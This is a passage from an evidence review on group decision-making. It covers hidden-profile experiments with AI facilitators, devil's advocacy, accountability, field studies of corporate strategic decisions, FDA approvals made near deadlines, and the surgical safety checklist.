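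But sharing information may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people partial information about a hiring decision, then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The participants hardly ever found the best option, although they read the record alone, without group pressure. People tend to discount facts that go against their first preference, so they can keep a poor first choice even after they learn the missing facts.

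Two recent experiments with AI facilitators make the distinction clearer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The facts each member received favoured the same wrong city. Groups had either no help, a reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or an AI model that encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of pros and cons. None of the facilitators knew any facts about the cities.

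The AI facilitator improved the discussion but not the decisions. Groups with the facilitator brought out about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61 per cent of the facilitated groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without help. However, only 23 per cent of the facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the 95 per cent range for the AI's effect runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

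Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad facts it had mentioned. This method would have picked the best city in 60 per cent of the groups without help and 63 per cent of those with the AI. At least 40 per cent of the AI-assisted groups must therefore have mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chosen another. Choices also depended more on facts about the early favourite than on facts about the best city. This pattern suggests that the AI improved the groups' search for information but did little to reduce bias in how they processed it, although a group may have good reasons to give some facts more weight than others.

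These groups also rated their success and productivity highly in every condition, although most of them had chosen the wrong city.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when members agreed too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings. All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the AI (33 per cent), in 26 of the 46 where it wrote to the whole group (57 per cent), and in 26 of the 46 where it wrote to each member privately (57 per cent).

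Better information sharing explains at most part of this gain. When the AI addressed the whole group, members disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. When it sent private messages instead, they disclosed 1.9, which was not clearly different from no help, yet these groups did just as well. Groups with either kind of facilitation sent nearly 60 per cent more messages of agreement. This may matter because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from groups that already had a correct majority and persuaded a last dissenter.

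The starting positions probably matter too. In the experiment with the cities, everyone began with facts that favoured the same wrong option. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one member in every group had reason to support the right one. The AI that argued for alternatives could build on that member's reasons. No experiment has yet varied the starting positions and the type of facilitation together, so this explanation is a guess.

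### Devil's advocates and sincere dissent

Janis recommended a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to attack the preferred plan. Dialectical inquiry is more demanding because part of the group must build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. At the chemical company, a devil's advocate would look for faults in the riverside plan, while dialectical inquiry would require a full case for another site.

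In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking, using business students who analysed a company's strategy. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better at exposing doubtful assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improved on simply following an expert's recommendation, while the case for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Devil's advocacy, the simpler method, is therefore a reasonable default unless the group lacks a serious alternative to the option it prefers.

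*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes the same trade-off in a hidden-profile task. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the facts everyone knows point more strongly to the wrong choice. Turner and colleagues suggest that a group already worried about its image may treat an appointed critic as another threat.

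Groups can also assign someone to defend each option. In Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Information sampling and group decision making*, groups that used such a procedure discussed more of both the shared and the unshared facts. Discussing more facts does not guarantee a better choice, as the experiment with the cities showed.

Charlan Nemeth questioned whether an assigned critic can replace a sincere one. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate, even when the two made much the same arguments. This is possibly because listeners know the assigned critic doesn't believe the arguments, so they need not worry that they themselves are wrong. A sincere dissenter also takes a social risk, which is a sign of conviction.

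Nemeth's finding is about the ideas that dissent stimulates, not whether the group then makes the right decision. It does not show that devil's advocates are useless, and Schwenk's results suggest they are not. But an organisation that already has a sincere dissenter should hear that person out before appointing a devil's advocate. The dissenter may be wrong, so the group still has to judge the argument on its merits.

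### Accountability for process and for results

Another remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. In a 1991 experiment, Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had groups play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Some members expected to answer for the decisions individually, some as a group, and some not at all. Esser reports that accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, took fewer risks and made better decisions. The effect was stronger when members were accountable individually. However, a single rater judged the decisions against two experts' solutions, so the improvement in quality is less certain than the changes in behaviour.

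A 1992 follow-up, in which groups ranked applicants for a business degree, found similar effects on the process among men but not among women. Kroon and her colleagues expected accountability to restrain a group that feared failure, but not one carried away by the prospect of a great success.

What people are held accountable for also matters. They may have to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Psychologists long favoured process accountability, because judging people by results punishes bad luck and can make them defensive. In 1996, for example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people made better probability judgements when they expected to explain their procedure than when they expected to answer only for their accuracy.

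In 2017, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported a much longer experiment that complicated that advice. More than a thousand people predicted world events in a ten-month tournament, and the researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge, and combining the two kept some of both benefits.

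A forecasting tournament suits outcome accountability unusually well because forecasters answer many questions and soon learn the results, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Someone who makes only four decisions, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect record and an 18 per cent chance of succeeding once or not at all. Judging people on four results would mostly reward or punish them for luck. Process accountability is more practical for rare decisions with slow results, but only if the process it rewards leads to better decisions, because otherwise people will learn to produce good paperwork instead.

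### Brief groups and invented decisions

Most laboratory groups exist for less than an hour and consist of strangers, who may not use information the way colleagues do. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when each member had some clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. Experiments with strangers may therefore exaggerate how badly established teams pool information and miss a benefit of familiarity that has little place in groupthink theory.

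The stakes are also low. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' experiment earned $2.80, plus $1.50 if their group chose correctly, so they all wanted the same answer. Departments in real organisations often benefit from different decisions and may hide facts. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared discussion groups with information markets, in which people trade on their predictions. The groups did better than the markets when members' interests agreed and worse when they conflicted, but people still trusted groups more.

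Laboratory tasks also cover only some of the defects on the list. Esser complains that in many of them groups rank options they are given instead of generating their own, so an incomplete survey of alternatives cannot occur. In a hidden profile, the members already hold all the facts between them, so nobody has to look for information that the whole group lacks. The experimenter also sets the objective, whereas a company's board may fail because it pursued the wrong one.

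Finally, the experiment usually ends when the group makes its choice. Members don't have to carry out the decision, so a contingency plan has no value and any falling-out between them can't disrupt the work. Researchers can therefore measure the benefits of a devil's advocate while missing most of the harm, which is one reason they have also surveyed conflict in real management teams.

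## Field studies of company decisions

Researchers can study many strategic decisions in companies, where the people who make a decision must then carry it out and go on working together. But researchers cannot randomly assign decision processes to companies, and they usually have to rely on what managers tell them. Their findings therefore depend heavily on whom they ask, when they ask, and what they count as success.

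### Fifty-two decisions followed over time

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 manufacturing companies. They interviewed managers about how each decision was made and later found out how well the decision had worked. Asking about the process first leaves less room for hindsight than asking about both at once.

The researchers measured procedural rationality by how far managers had looked for relevant information, analysed it, used quantitative methods, and focused on what was crucial. Political behaviour meant pursuing one's own interests through power, bargaining and concealment. They judged a decision's success by how far it achieved the objectives management had set for it.

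Procedural rationality covers only some of the seven defects. The chemical company's board could score well on it without looking for a third site or planning for a late permit. In an earlier analysis of 61 decisions from the 24 companies, Dean and Sharfman also found that procedural rationality was independent of political behaviour. For example, a director might commission an excellent flood survey and then hide it from colleagues who favour another site.

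Decisions made with more procedural rationality were more successful, and those made with more political behaviour were less successful. With 52 decisions and three other factors in the analysis, a factor's correlation with success has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so neither effect can have been tiny in this sample. But small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and two decisions by the same company are not fully independent.

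Dean and Sharfman controlled for how favourable the business environment was. Circumstances affect the process as well as the result, so without this control an easy market could have made both look good. Their earlier paper, *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision-Making Process* (1993), had found that competitive threat, outside control of the company and uncertainty about the issue were all related to how rationally managers proceeded.

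They also controlled for how well the company implemented the decision, which is harder to justify. Suppose the chemical company's board consults the plant's future managers about the site, and those managers then build the plant on time because they believe in the plan. Better implementation is then a mediator, one of the ways in which a good process produces a good result. If process affects implementation by 0.4 on a standardised scale, implementation affects success by 0.5, and process also has a direct effect of 0.2, the total effect is

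0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

An analysis that controls for implementation would show only the 0.2. But well-run companies may be good at both deciding and implementing, in which case the control removes a misleading part of the correlation. The correlation without this control is more useful for forecasting, because nobody knows on the day of a decision how well the company will carry it out.

### Thirty teams in a crisis

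Choi and Kim got a much weaker result for process defects. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team briefly discussed and agreed on a crisis from the past year that had involved most of its members, such as a fire at a petrol station or a competitor's new branch. Members then individually filled in a questionnaire on six of the seven defects (all but the failure to reconsider rejected options), six of the eight symptoms of groupthink, and how well the team had resolved the crisis.

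If the same person rates both process and performance, a good mood or a general liking for the team can raise both scores. Choi and Kim therefore randomly split each team in half and correlated one half's ratings of the process with the other half's ratings of performance. The table shows the correlations with performance before and after this split.

| | Same members rated both | Different halves of the team |
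|---|---|---|
| Process defects | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Concurrence-seeking | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Group identity | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Communication and use of resources within the team | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Dealings with other teams and senior managers | 0.71 | 0.56 |

With different raters, only group identity and dealings outside the team were significantly related to performance. The correlation between process defects and performance was −0.21, but with 30 teams the 95 per cent range runs from about −0.53 to 0.16. That range includes both a strong harmful effect and no effect, so the result is not good evidence that process defects are harmless. Even a correlation of about 0.2 can reflect a difference in success rates that most managers would care about.

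The study is more damaging to the idea that groupthink is a single syndrome. If the six symptoms belonged together, teams that reported one should have tended to report the others. But the combined scale's reliability was only 0.25, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Choi and Kim then found that the items formed two clusters, which they called concurrence-seeking (pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away contrary information) and group identity (belief in the group's morality, unanimity and invulnerability).

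Teams with more concurrence-seeking had more process defects (r = 0.44, with different people rating each), as Janis would have predicted, while teams with a stronger group identity had fewer (r = −0.41). But even the new scales had reliabilities of only 0.67 and 0.45, and Choi and Kim created them after seeing the data, so they called these results tentative.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the surprising result for group identity. The researchers measured the illusion of invulnerability by asking whether members had been confident that they could produce high-quality solutions, but a competent team could have good reason for such confidence. Janis meant confidence that the facts did not support, which a questionnaire can hardly detect without a separate measure of the team's ability.

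Hindsight could also have produced the result. Members of a team that has just come through a crisis may remember having been united and confident, even if they argued at the time. In Staw's experiment, false news about a group's performance changed how members described the group. Splitting the team does not remove this bias, because both halves know how the crisis ended. The conversation before the survey may also have made their memories more alike.

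Choi and Kim acknowledged this problem but suggested that confidence might give a team the energy to carry out a difficult plan. They thought it might become harmful when group identity was very strong. That is plausible and would fit Janis's cases of overconfident governments, but a survey taken after the event cannot separate the effect of confidence from hindsight.

They also proposed that implementation might connect the decision process to performance. In their model, teams with fewer process defects communicated and used their resources better (internal activities). This helped them deal with the rest of the company (external activities), which improved performance. The evidence for the early steps depends heavily on who did the rating. When the same members rated everything, process defects correlated at −0.51 with internal activities, and internal activities at 0.55 with external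 ones. When different halves of the team rated the two measures, the correlations fell to −0.01 and 0.05. Implementation may well be a mediator, but this study provides little evidence for it.

### When a failed decision is one that nobody uses

Paul Nutt of Ohio State University collected a much larger set of decisions over two decades. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 decisions at companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada, on matters from new products to staff cuts. For each case, a senior executive suggested a decision, and Nutt interviewed the manager responsible for it and another person who knew it well. He wrote a summary, and the two corrected it until it matched their memories. He then sorted the cases by the tactics managers had used. A colleague repeated the sorting and agreed with him on 90 per cent of the cases.

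About half the decisions failed, meaning the organisation was not fully using them two years later. The failure rate varied greatly with how managers set the direction for a decision.

| How managers set the direction | Share of decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Started from a ready-made idea | 37% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem and looked for a remedy | 26% | 44% |
| Set an objective and searched for ways to meet it | 30% | 58% |
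| Showed that others performed better, then suggested ways to improve | 7% | 92% |

Nutt's clearest example of a ready-made idea is a solar heat pump that an air-conditioning manufacturer wanted to sell. To get the licence, the company agreed to develop a key component, and it spent eight years looking for a material that would work. The chief executive never tried to redesign the pump without the component or to find another energy-efficient product. He dropped the project only when energy prices fell. He had made an incomplete survey of alternatives and then failed to re-examine his preferred choice.

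Managers considered several options in fewer than a fifth of Nutt's cases. Those decisions succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when managers developed only one option. If a fifth of the decisions had several options, the 95 per cent range for the difference is roughly 2 to 26 percentage points, and the correlation between considering several options and success is about 0.11. This correlation is small, but it covers only one of the seven defects.

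The main reason for caution is that Nutt judged success mainly by whether a decision was still in use after two years. The riverside plant would count as a success if it was still running then, even if it flooded in the third year. One of Nutt's cases concerned the marketing of infant formula in developing countries, and that decision would count as a success if the company kept to it, even if infants were harmed. A board that sensibly abandoned a bad plan would count as having failed. Nutt reports that decisions still in use also tended to get higher ratings for their value, which reduces this concern somewhat, but those ratings came from people inside the organisation.

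The measure also favours some tactics almost by definition. After two years, organisations were still fully using 35 per cent of the decisions that managers announced by edict, compared with 73 per cent of those in which managers involved the people affected. Participation may have led to better plans, or just made people less inclined to sabotage them. Managers may also resort to edicts when they expect resistance. Nutt argues that persuading people of the need for change worked regardless of initial resistance, urgency or importance, but only 26 cases used that approach.

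Even so, Nutt's cases are useful evidence about implementation. In one, a firm tried to make its departments adopt an information system that a subsidiary had been unable to sell elsewhere. The department chosen for a trial fed the system false data and cited the resulting malfunctions as proof of bad design. A thorough comparison of rival systems might have led the firm to a better product, but it would not have won the department's cooperation.

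### Fast decisions in a fast-moving industry

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined whether quick decisions have more defects, as they should if a careful process always takes longer. The study covered eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing rapidly. Eisenhardt's team interviewed 53 executives, asking about facts and events rather than interpretations. They compared several people's accounts of one or two major decisions at each firm.

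Four firms made these decisions in 1.5 to 4 months, and the other four took 6 to 18 months. The fast firms used more information and developed more alternatives than the slow ones. They got advice from experienced counsellors as well as from the wider team. They also relied less on forecasts than on current information about their operations and competitors, which they could use without commissioning a new study. Eisenhardt concluded that fast decisions made in this way led to better performance.

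Eisenhardt's study is good evidence that executives can decide quickly and still use a careful process, at least if they already follow their business closely. It is weaker evidence that speed improves performance. She developed her propositions from the eight firms she studied, so they need testing on others. A successful firm may also find it easier to decide quickly because it has money to spare and its executives trust one another.

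Politics may slow decisions down. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988), also a study of eight microcomputer firms, found that politics arose where power was concentrated at the top. Autocratic chief executives played politics themselves and provoked it among their subordinates. A domineering leader might therefore harm decisions by making colleagues scheme, as well as by making them agree too readily.

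More recently, *Fast and high quality decision making* proposed that top teams can make faster and better decisions if every member has equal access to important information. Members would reach agreement more easily, have less room for political manoeuvring, and avoid the hidden-profile problem.

### Thorough analysis in unstable markets

Field studies support opposing views on whether analysing everything helps managers in a changing market. It might hurt their results, since their information may be out of date before they act, or improve them, because old habits are a poor guide to new conditions.

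In 1984, Fredrickson and Mitchell asked 109 executives from 27 firms in an unstable industry how their firms would handle an imaginary decision. Firms with a more exhaustive process performed worse. In Fredrickson's parallel study of 38 firms in a stable industry, those with a more exhaustive process performed better. A follow-up several years later found both results again.

Bourgeois and Eisenhardt came to the opposite conclusion in their 1988 study of four microcomputer firms, where the firms that analysed decisions more thoroughly performed better. In a 1995 survey of 101 manufacturers, Priem and colleagues also linked rational procedures to performance in changing markets, but not in stable ones. Hough and White later studied 400 decisions by 54 executive teams in a simulation and found no link between rationality and decision quality when conditions were changing.

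Dean and Sharfman found no effect of instability on the benefit of procedural rationality, but their sample was too small to rule one out. If half their decisions had come from stable markets and half from unstable ones, the correlation between procedural rationality and outcomes would have had to differ greatly between the halves to be significant, for example 0.5 in one and slightly below zero in the other.

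Part of the disagreement may come from treating all instability as the same. In 2004, Atuahene-Gima and Li surveyed 373 Chinese technology firms about new products. A comprehensive process helped performance more when customer demand was uncertain, but less when the technology was uncertain. This may be because a company can ask customers what they want, but research may not reveal which technology will win. The kind of information probably matters too. Eisenhardt's fast firms kept close track of what was happening in their unpredictable market instead of trying to forecast it.

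The amount of analysis may also matter. In Miller's 2008 study of 85 American organisations, performance in calm markets rose with comprehensiveness up to a point and then fell, as one would expect if the drawbacks of extra analysis eventually outweigh its benefits. In turbulent markets, comprehensiveness helped only at high levels. A study that assumes a straight-line relationship could find a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on how thorough its companies were.

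Other studies also support rational procedures. In *Influences on strategic decision effectiveness* (2007), Elbanna and Child found that decisions made more rationally at 169 Egyptian manufacturers were more effective, especially in hostile environments and when the decision was uncertain. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) found that procedural rationality was important to the performance of 103 high-technology alliances, but they collected their data at one time.

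In *Method in the madness?*, Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021) carried out a meta-analysis of research on decision comprehensiveness and also considered how fast companies' environments were changing. In *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, Miller and McKee (2021) called the meta-analysis generally well conducted but disputed some of its conclusions. There is still no good basis for assuming that a careful process matters more or less in an unstable market.

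### Disagreement at the top

Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, applied the Q-sort to seven Fortune 500 companies. They compared each company's top team when it was succeeding with its top team when it was failing, which controls for many of the differences between companies. Successful teams broadly resembled the ideal pattern for vigilance, and failing teams resembled the pattern for groupthink, but the fit was far from perfect.

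Some exceptions contradict Janis's advice. Successful teams could be cohesive, willing to take risks and led by someone with strong opinions, and failing teams sometimes debated so much that they split into factions. As with the Q-sort of historical cases, the descriptions came from accounts of companies whose fortunes were already known, so hindsight may have made the teams seem closer to the ideal patterns than they were. Hindsight is less likely to explain the exceptions, because a writer who wanted to blame groupthink for a failure would be unlikely to invent excessive debate.

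The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because losing money can itself cause a company's executives to quarrel. Peterson, Owens and Martorana examined this question in *Cause or effect?* (1999), a follow-up on the same kind of teams.

A much larger body of research also suggests that divided teams do badly. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined studies of strategic dissent, meaning differences among top managers about the company's goals and strategy. Dissent damaged relations between the managers and disrupted how they exchanged, discussed and combined information.

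According to InnovationMap, the analysis covered 78 papers, and in every paper with a prediction, the researchers had expected dissent to help. That makes the result more convincing, since bias from the researchers' expectations would have pushed it the other way. But it does not rule out that poor performance causes dissent.

This is compatible with experiments in which a devil's advocate improved a group's decision, because a devil's advocate attacks the plan but shares the group's goal. Two directors who disagree about whether the chemical company should make chemicals at all each have a reason to withhold facts that would help the other, and neither can win the argument just by showing that a site floods.

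Samba and colleagues' result is also compatible with a link between process quality and outcomes. Such a link would predict that a company does worse if dissent makes its executives worse at handling information. In practice, a board whose members have different views also needs somebody to make sure that it uses what they know.

### Why the results differ

The disagreements between these studies are smaller than they look once one allows for what each of them measured.

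| Study | What counted as a good outcome | When researchers learned about the process | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Sharfman | The decision met management's objectives | Before the follow-up on results | Rational procedures helped and politics hurt |
| Nutt | The organisation was still using the decision | Before the two-year check | Several options did better than one |
| Eisenhardt | The company performed well | During the decision or soon after | Fast, well-informed firms did better |
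| Choi and Kim | Members thought they had resolved the crisis well | After the crisis | Defects had a weak negative link that was not significant |
| Peterson and colleagues | The company was succeeding at the time | Afterwards, from historical accounts | Successful teams were mostly more vigilant |

Dean and Sharfman's study and Nutt's deserve the most weight on timing, because managers described the process before the final result was known. The managers may still have had a good idea of how the decision was turning out, since some plans fail within weeks. Both studies found that better processes went with better results. Choi and Kim's estimate is in the same direction and is too imprecise to contradict them. A true correlation of around 0.2 would be compatible with all three studies, but their results cannot simply be averaged because they measured different parts of the process.

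In *The case for behavioral strategy* (McKinsey Quarterly, 2010), Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony surveyed about 1,000 business decisions and concluded that the quality of the decision process mattered about six times as much as the quality of the analysis. But the executives themselves rated both the process and the result in retrospect, so those who were pleased with an investment may have remembered the discussion as better than it was. The large sample does not reduce this bias, because it affects every answer. McKinsey also sells advice on how to make decisions, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding.

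The choice of outcome may account for most of the remaining disagreement. Many researchers who wanted to know whether a careful process leads to better decisions actually tested whether companies with a careful process earned more. A company's profits depend on hundreds of decisions, as well as on its competitors and the economy. Suppose that the success of one major decision accounts for a tenth of the variation in profits between companies, and that process quality correlates with that success at 0.3. The correlation between process quality and profits would then be

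0.3 × √0.1 ≈ 0.09

A study would need nearly 900 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link. Companies that habitually decide carefully should show a stronger link, because the benefits add up over many decisions. But good general management could then produce the same pattern, since a company that surveys its options well probably also hires well and maintains its machines.

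## Outcome records from drug approval and surgery

Drug regulators approve dozens of medicines a year under the same rules, and surgeons carry out similar operations thousands of times. Both fields keep records of the harm that follows, which is rarely possible for wars and corporate strategies. Researchers have used these records to study two simple features of a decision process: whether a regulator approved a drug shortly before a deadline, and whether a surgical team used a safety checklist.

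### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no deadlines when it reviewed new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency would review nine out of ten applications within a set time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for most others, later cut to ten. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars.

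In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Their manufacturers also had 3.3 times the odds of discontinuing at least one dosage form, though manufacturers often do that because a product sells badly.

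The FDA disputed the figures at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce them. It also quoted Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, who objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group was small, and correcting a few dates or withdrawals could change the odds ratios substantially. Three FDA staff members took their objections to the journal that had published the study.

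Carpenter maintained the finding in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), written with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues. They analysed 337 drugs and controlled for each drug's novelty, its priority status, the disease it treated and the manufacturer's experience. The odds ratios were now 6.9 for withdrawals and 3.3 for boxed warnings. FDA staff objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*, where Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that this analysis left out obvious confounding factors and contained several clear data errors. When they used a cleaned data set and added plausible controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

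Two further studies also disagreed with each other. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used the FDA's internal records and found no association between review time windows and either outcome. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) counted a wider set of events, including the FDA's safety communications, and found that drugs approved near the deadline had almost twice as many as other drugs.

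| Study | Drugs | Outcome | Near-deadline drugs compared with others (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Safety withdrawal | Odds 6.9 times as high (1.5 to 32) |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New boxed warning | Odds 3.3 times as high (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | No association |
| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | 222 | Any of three kinds of safety event | Rate 1.9 times as high (1.2 to 3.1) |

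The largest ratios are the least reliable because withdrawals are rare. The FDA staff's study included 11 withdrawals among 219 drugs. The study with the wider set of events included three among 222 drugs, along with 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, according to HealthDay.

Samples of this size can also miss a real effect. Suppose that half of the 219 drugs in the FDA staff's study won approval near their deadline, and that this raised the odds of a boxed warning 1.9 times. With 30 such warnings in the sample, the study would have had only a little over a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. The FDA staff were also assessing their own agency's decisions, although they had the best access to the records. The evidence as a whole fits a modest association better than a fivefold increase or no association.

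### What an approval date measures

A drug's approval date is recorded the same day, and a later withdrawal cannot change it. Nobody has to judge how carefully the reviewers worked. Measures based on approval timing therefore avoid the hindsight bias that affects the coding of crises and most surveys of managers.

The deadlines also affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. With the deadlines in place, that chance was eight times as high for priority drugs in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines, it had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month, and the peak moved to the tenth after Congress shortened the limit. Differences between the drugs themselves would not easily explain that shift.

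But the date shows only that reviewers were short of time, not what they left undone. Some evidence on that comes from a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, in which FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Doctors rely on the doses and warnings on labels, so a hasty label can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It may have consulted them least about drugs in the final two months, but only one of their two analyses showed this clearly.

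The main confounder is the difficulty of the application. Reviewers can approve a drug with clean trial results early, while one with puzzling results may take all the time available. Suppose that 5 per cent of drugs with clean results and 20 per cent of those with puzzling results later have safety problems, however long the review takes.

| | Straightforward | Ambiguous | Later safety problems |
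|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early approvals | 80 | 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 100 approvals at the deadline | 40 | 60 | 2 + 12 = 14 |

In this invented example, near-deadline drugs have 1.75 times as many problems even though haste did no harm, which is close to the ratio of 1.9 in the study of 222 drugs. The same study gives another reason to suspect that difficulty explains the ratio. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as the others, so a short review was apparently more often a sign of a good application than of a careless regulator.

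Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed. The results still pointed to harm from deadlines. This is a better comparison than early approvals against late ones, although drugs, companies and safety monitoring had all changed between the two periods.

### The December rush

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent of those in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and just before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United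 States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending reviews before the year ends. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, and found about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects for those approved in December. The European estimate is clearly statistically significant, but the American one narrowly misses the usual threshold. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 per cent more reports, as one might expect if reviewers were busier.

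A count of reports is a rough measure of danger, because a safe drug with millions of users can generate more reports than a harmful drug with few. In the American data, the effect remained after controlling for market size. Drugs approved in December also didn't seem to be harder cases, since they were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked. But the estimates may be less certain than they look, because Cohen and colleagues counted a drug once for every disease it treats, and adjusted for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for repeated entries of the same drug.

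The researchers also checked whether companies timed risky applications to arrive when reviewers were busiest. They identified the American drugs that would have received a decision in December if reviews had run on time. These drugs had no more adverse effects than others, which is evidence against such timing. The result is also weak evidence against harm from the rush. If December reviews were lax, drugs due that month should have fared somewhat worse, because more of them would have been decided in December. But many reviews did not finish on schedule, which would have diluted any effect.

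The possible harm is large. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug from another month drew about 1,200 reports. An extra 20 per cent comes to roughly 18,500 reports, and deaths make up 7.6 per cent of American reports:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

Other assumptions took the estimate as high as 9,000. These figures depend on the assumption that the drugs caused every extra reported death and that rushed approval was the reason, so they indicate little more than scale. They also leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that a laxer review could do good on balance if regulators are normally too cautious. Studies of approved drugs can measure the harm from approving drugs too easily, but not the harm from refusing or delaying useful ones.

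Their proposed remedies would be easy to adopt. A regulator could cap the number of approvals each month, or hold year-end approvals for a second review in January, similar to the "second-chance" meeting Janis recommended.

Deadlines still strongly influence FDA reviews. The agency's performance report for 2025 shows that all of that year's completed reviews of entirely new drugs were on time, which leaves researchers hardly any late decisions for comparison. A newer programme, which promises approval in as little as one month for drugs that serve "U.S. national interests", may provide a sharper comparison. Early in 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* that some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill had heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. A record of any steps they skipped would measure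 process more directly than a decision date does. However, the agency had also delayed two drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, introduce themselves by name, and count the sponges and needles. Most items guard against a known mistake that staff know how to prevent or correct.

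In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals in eight countries, including ones in Seattle and in Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

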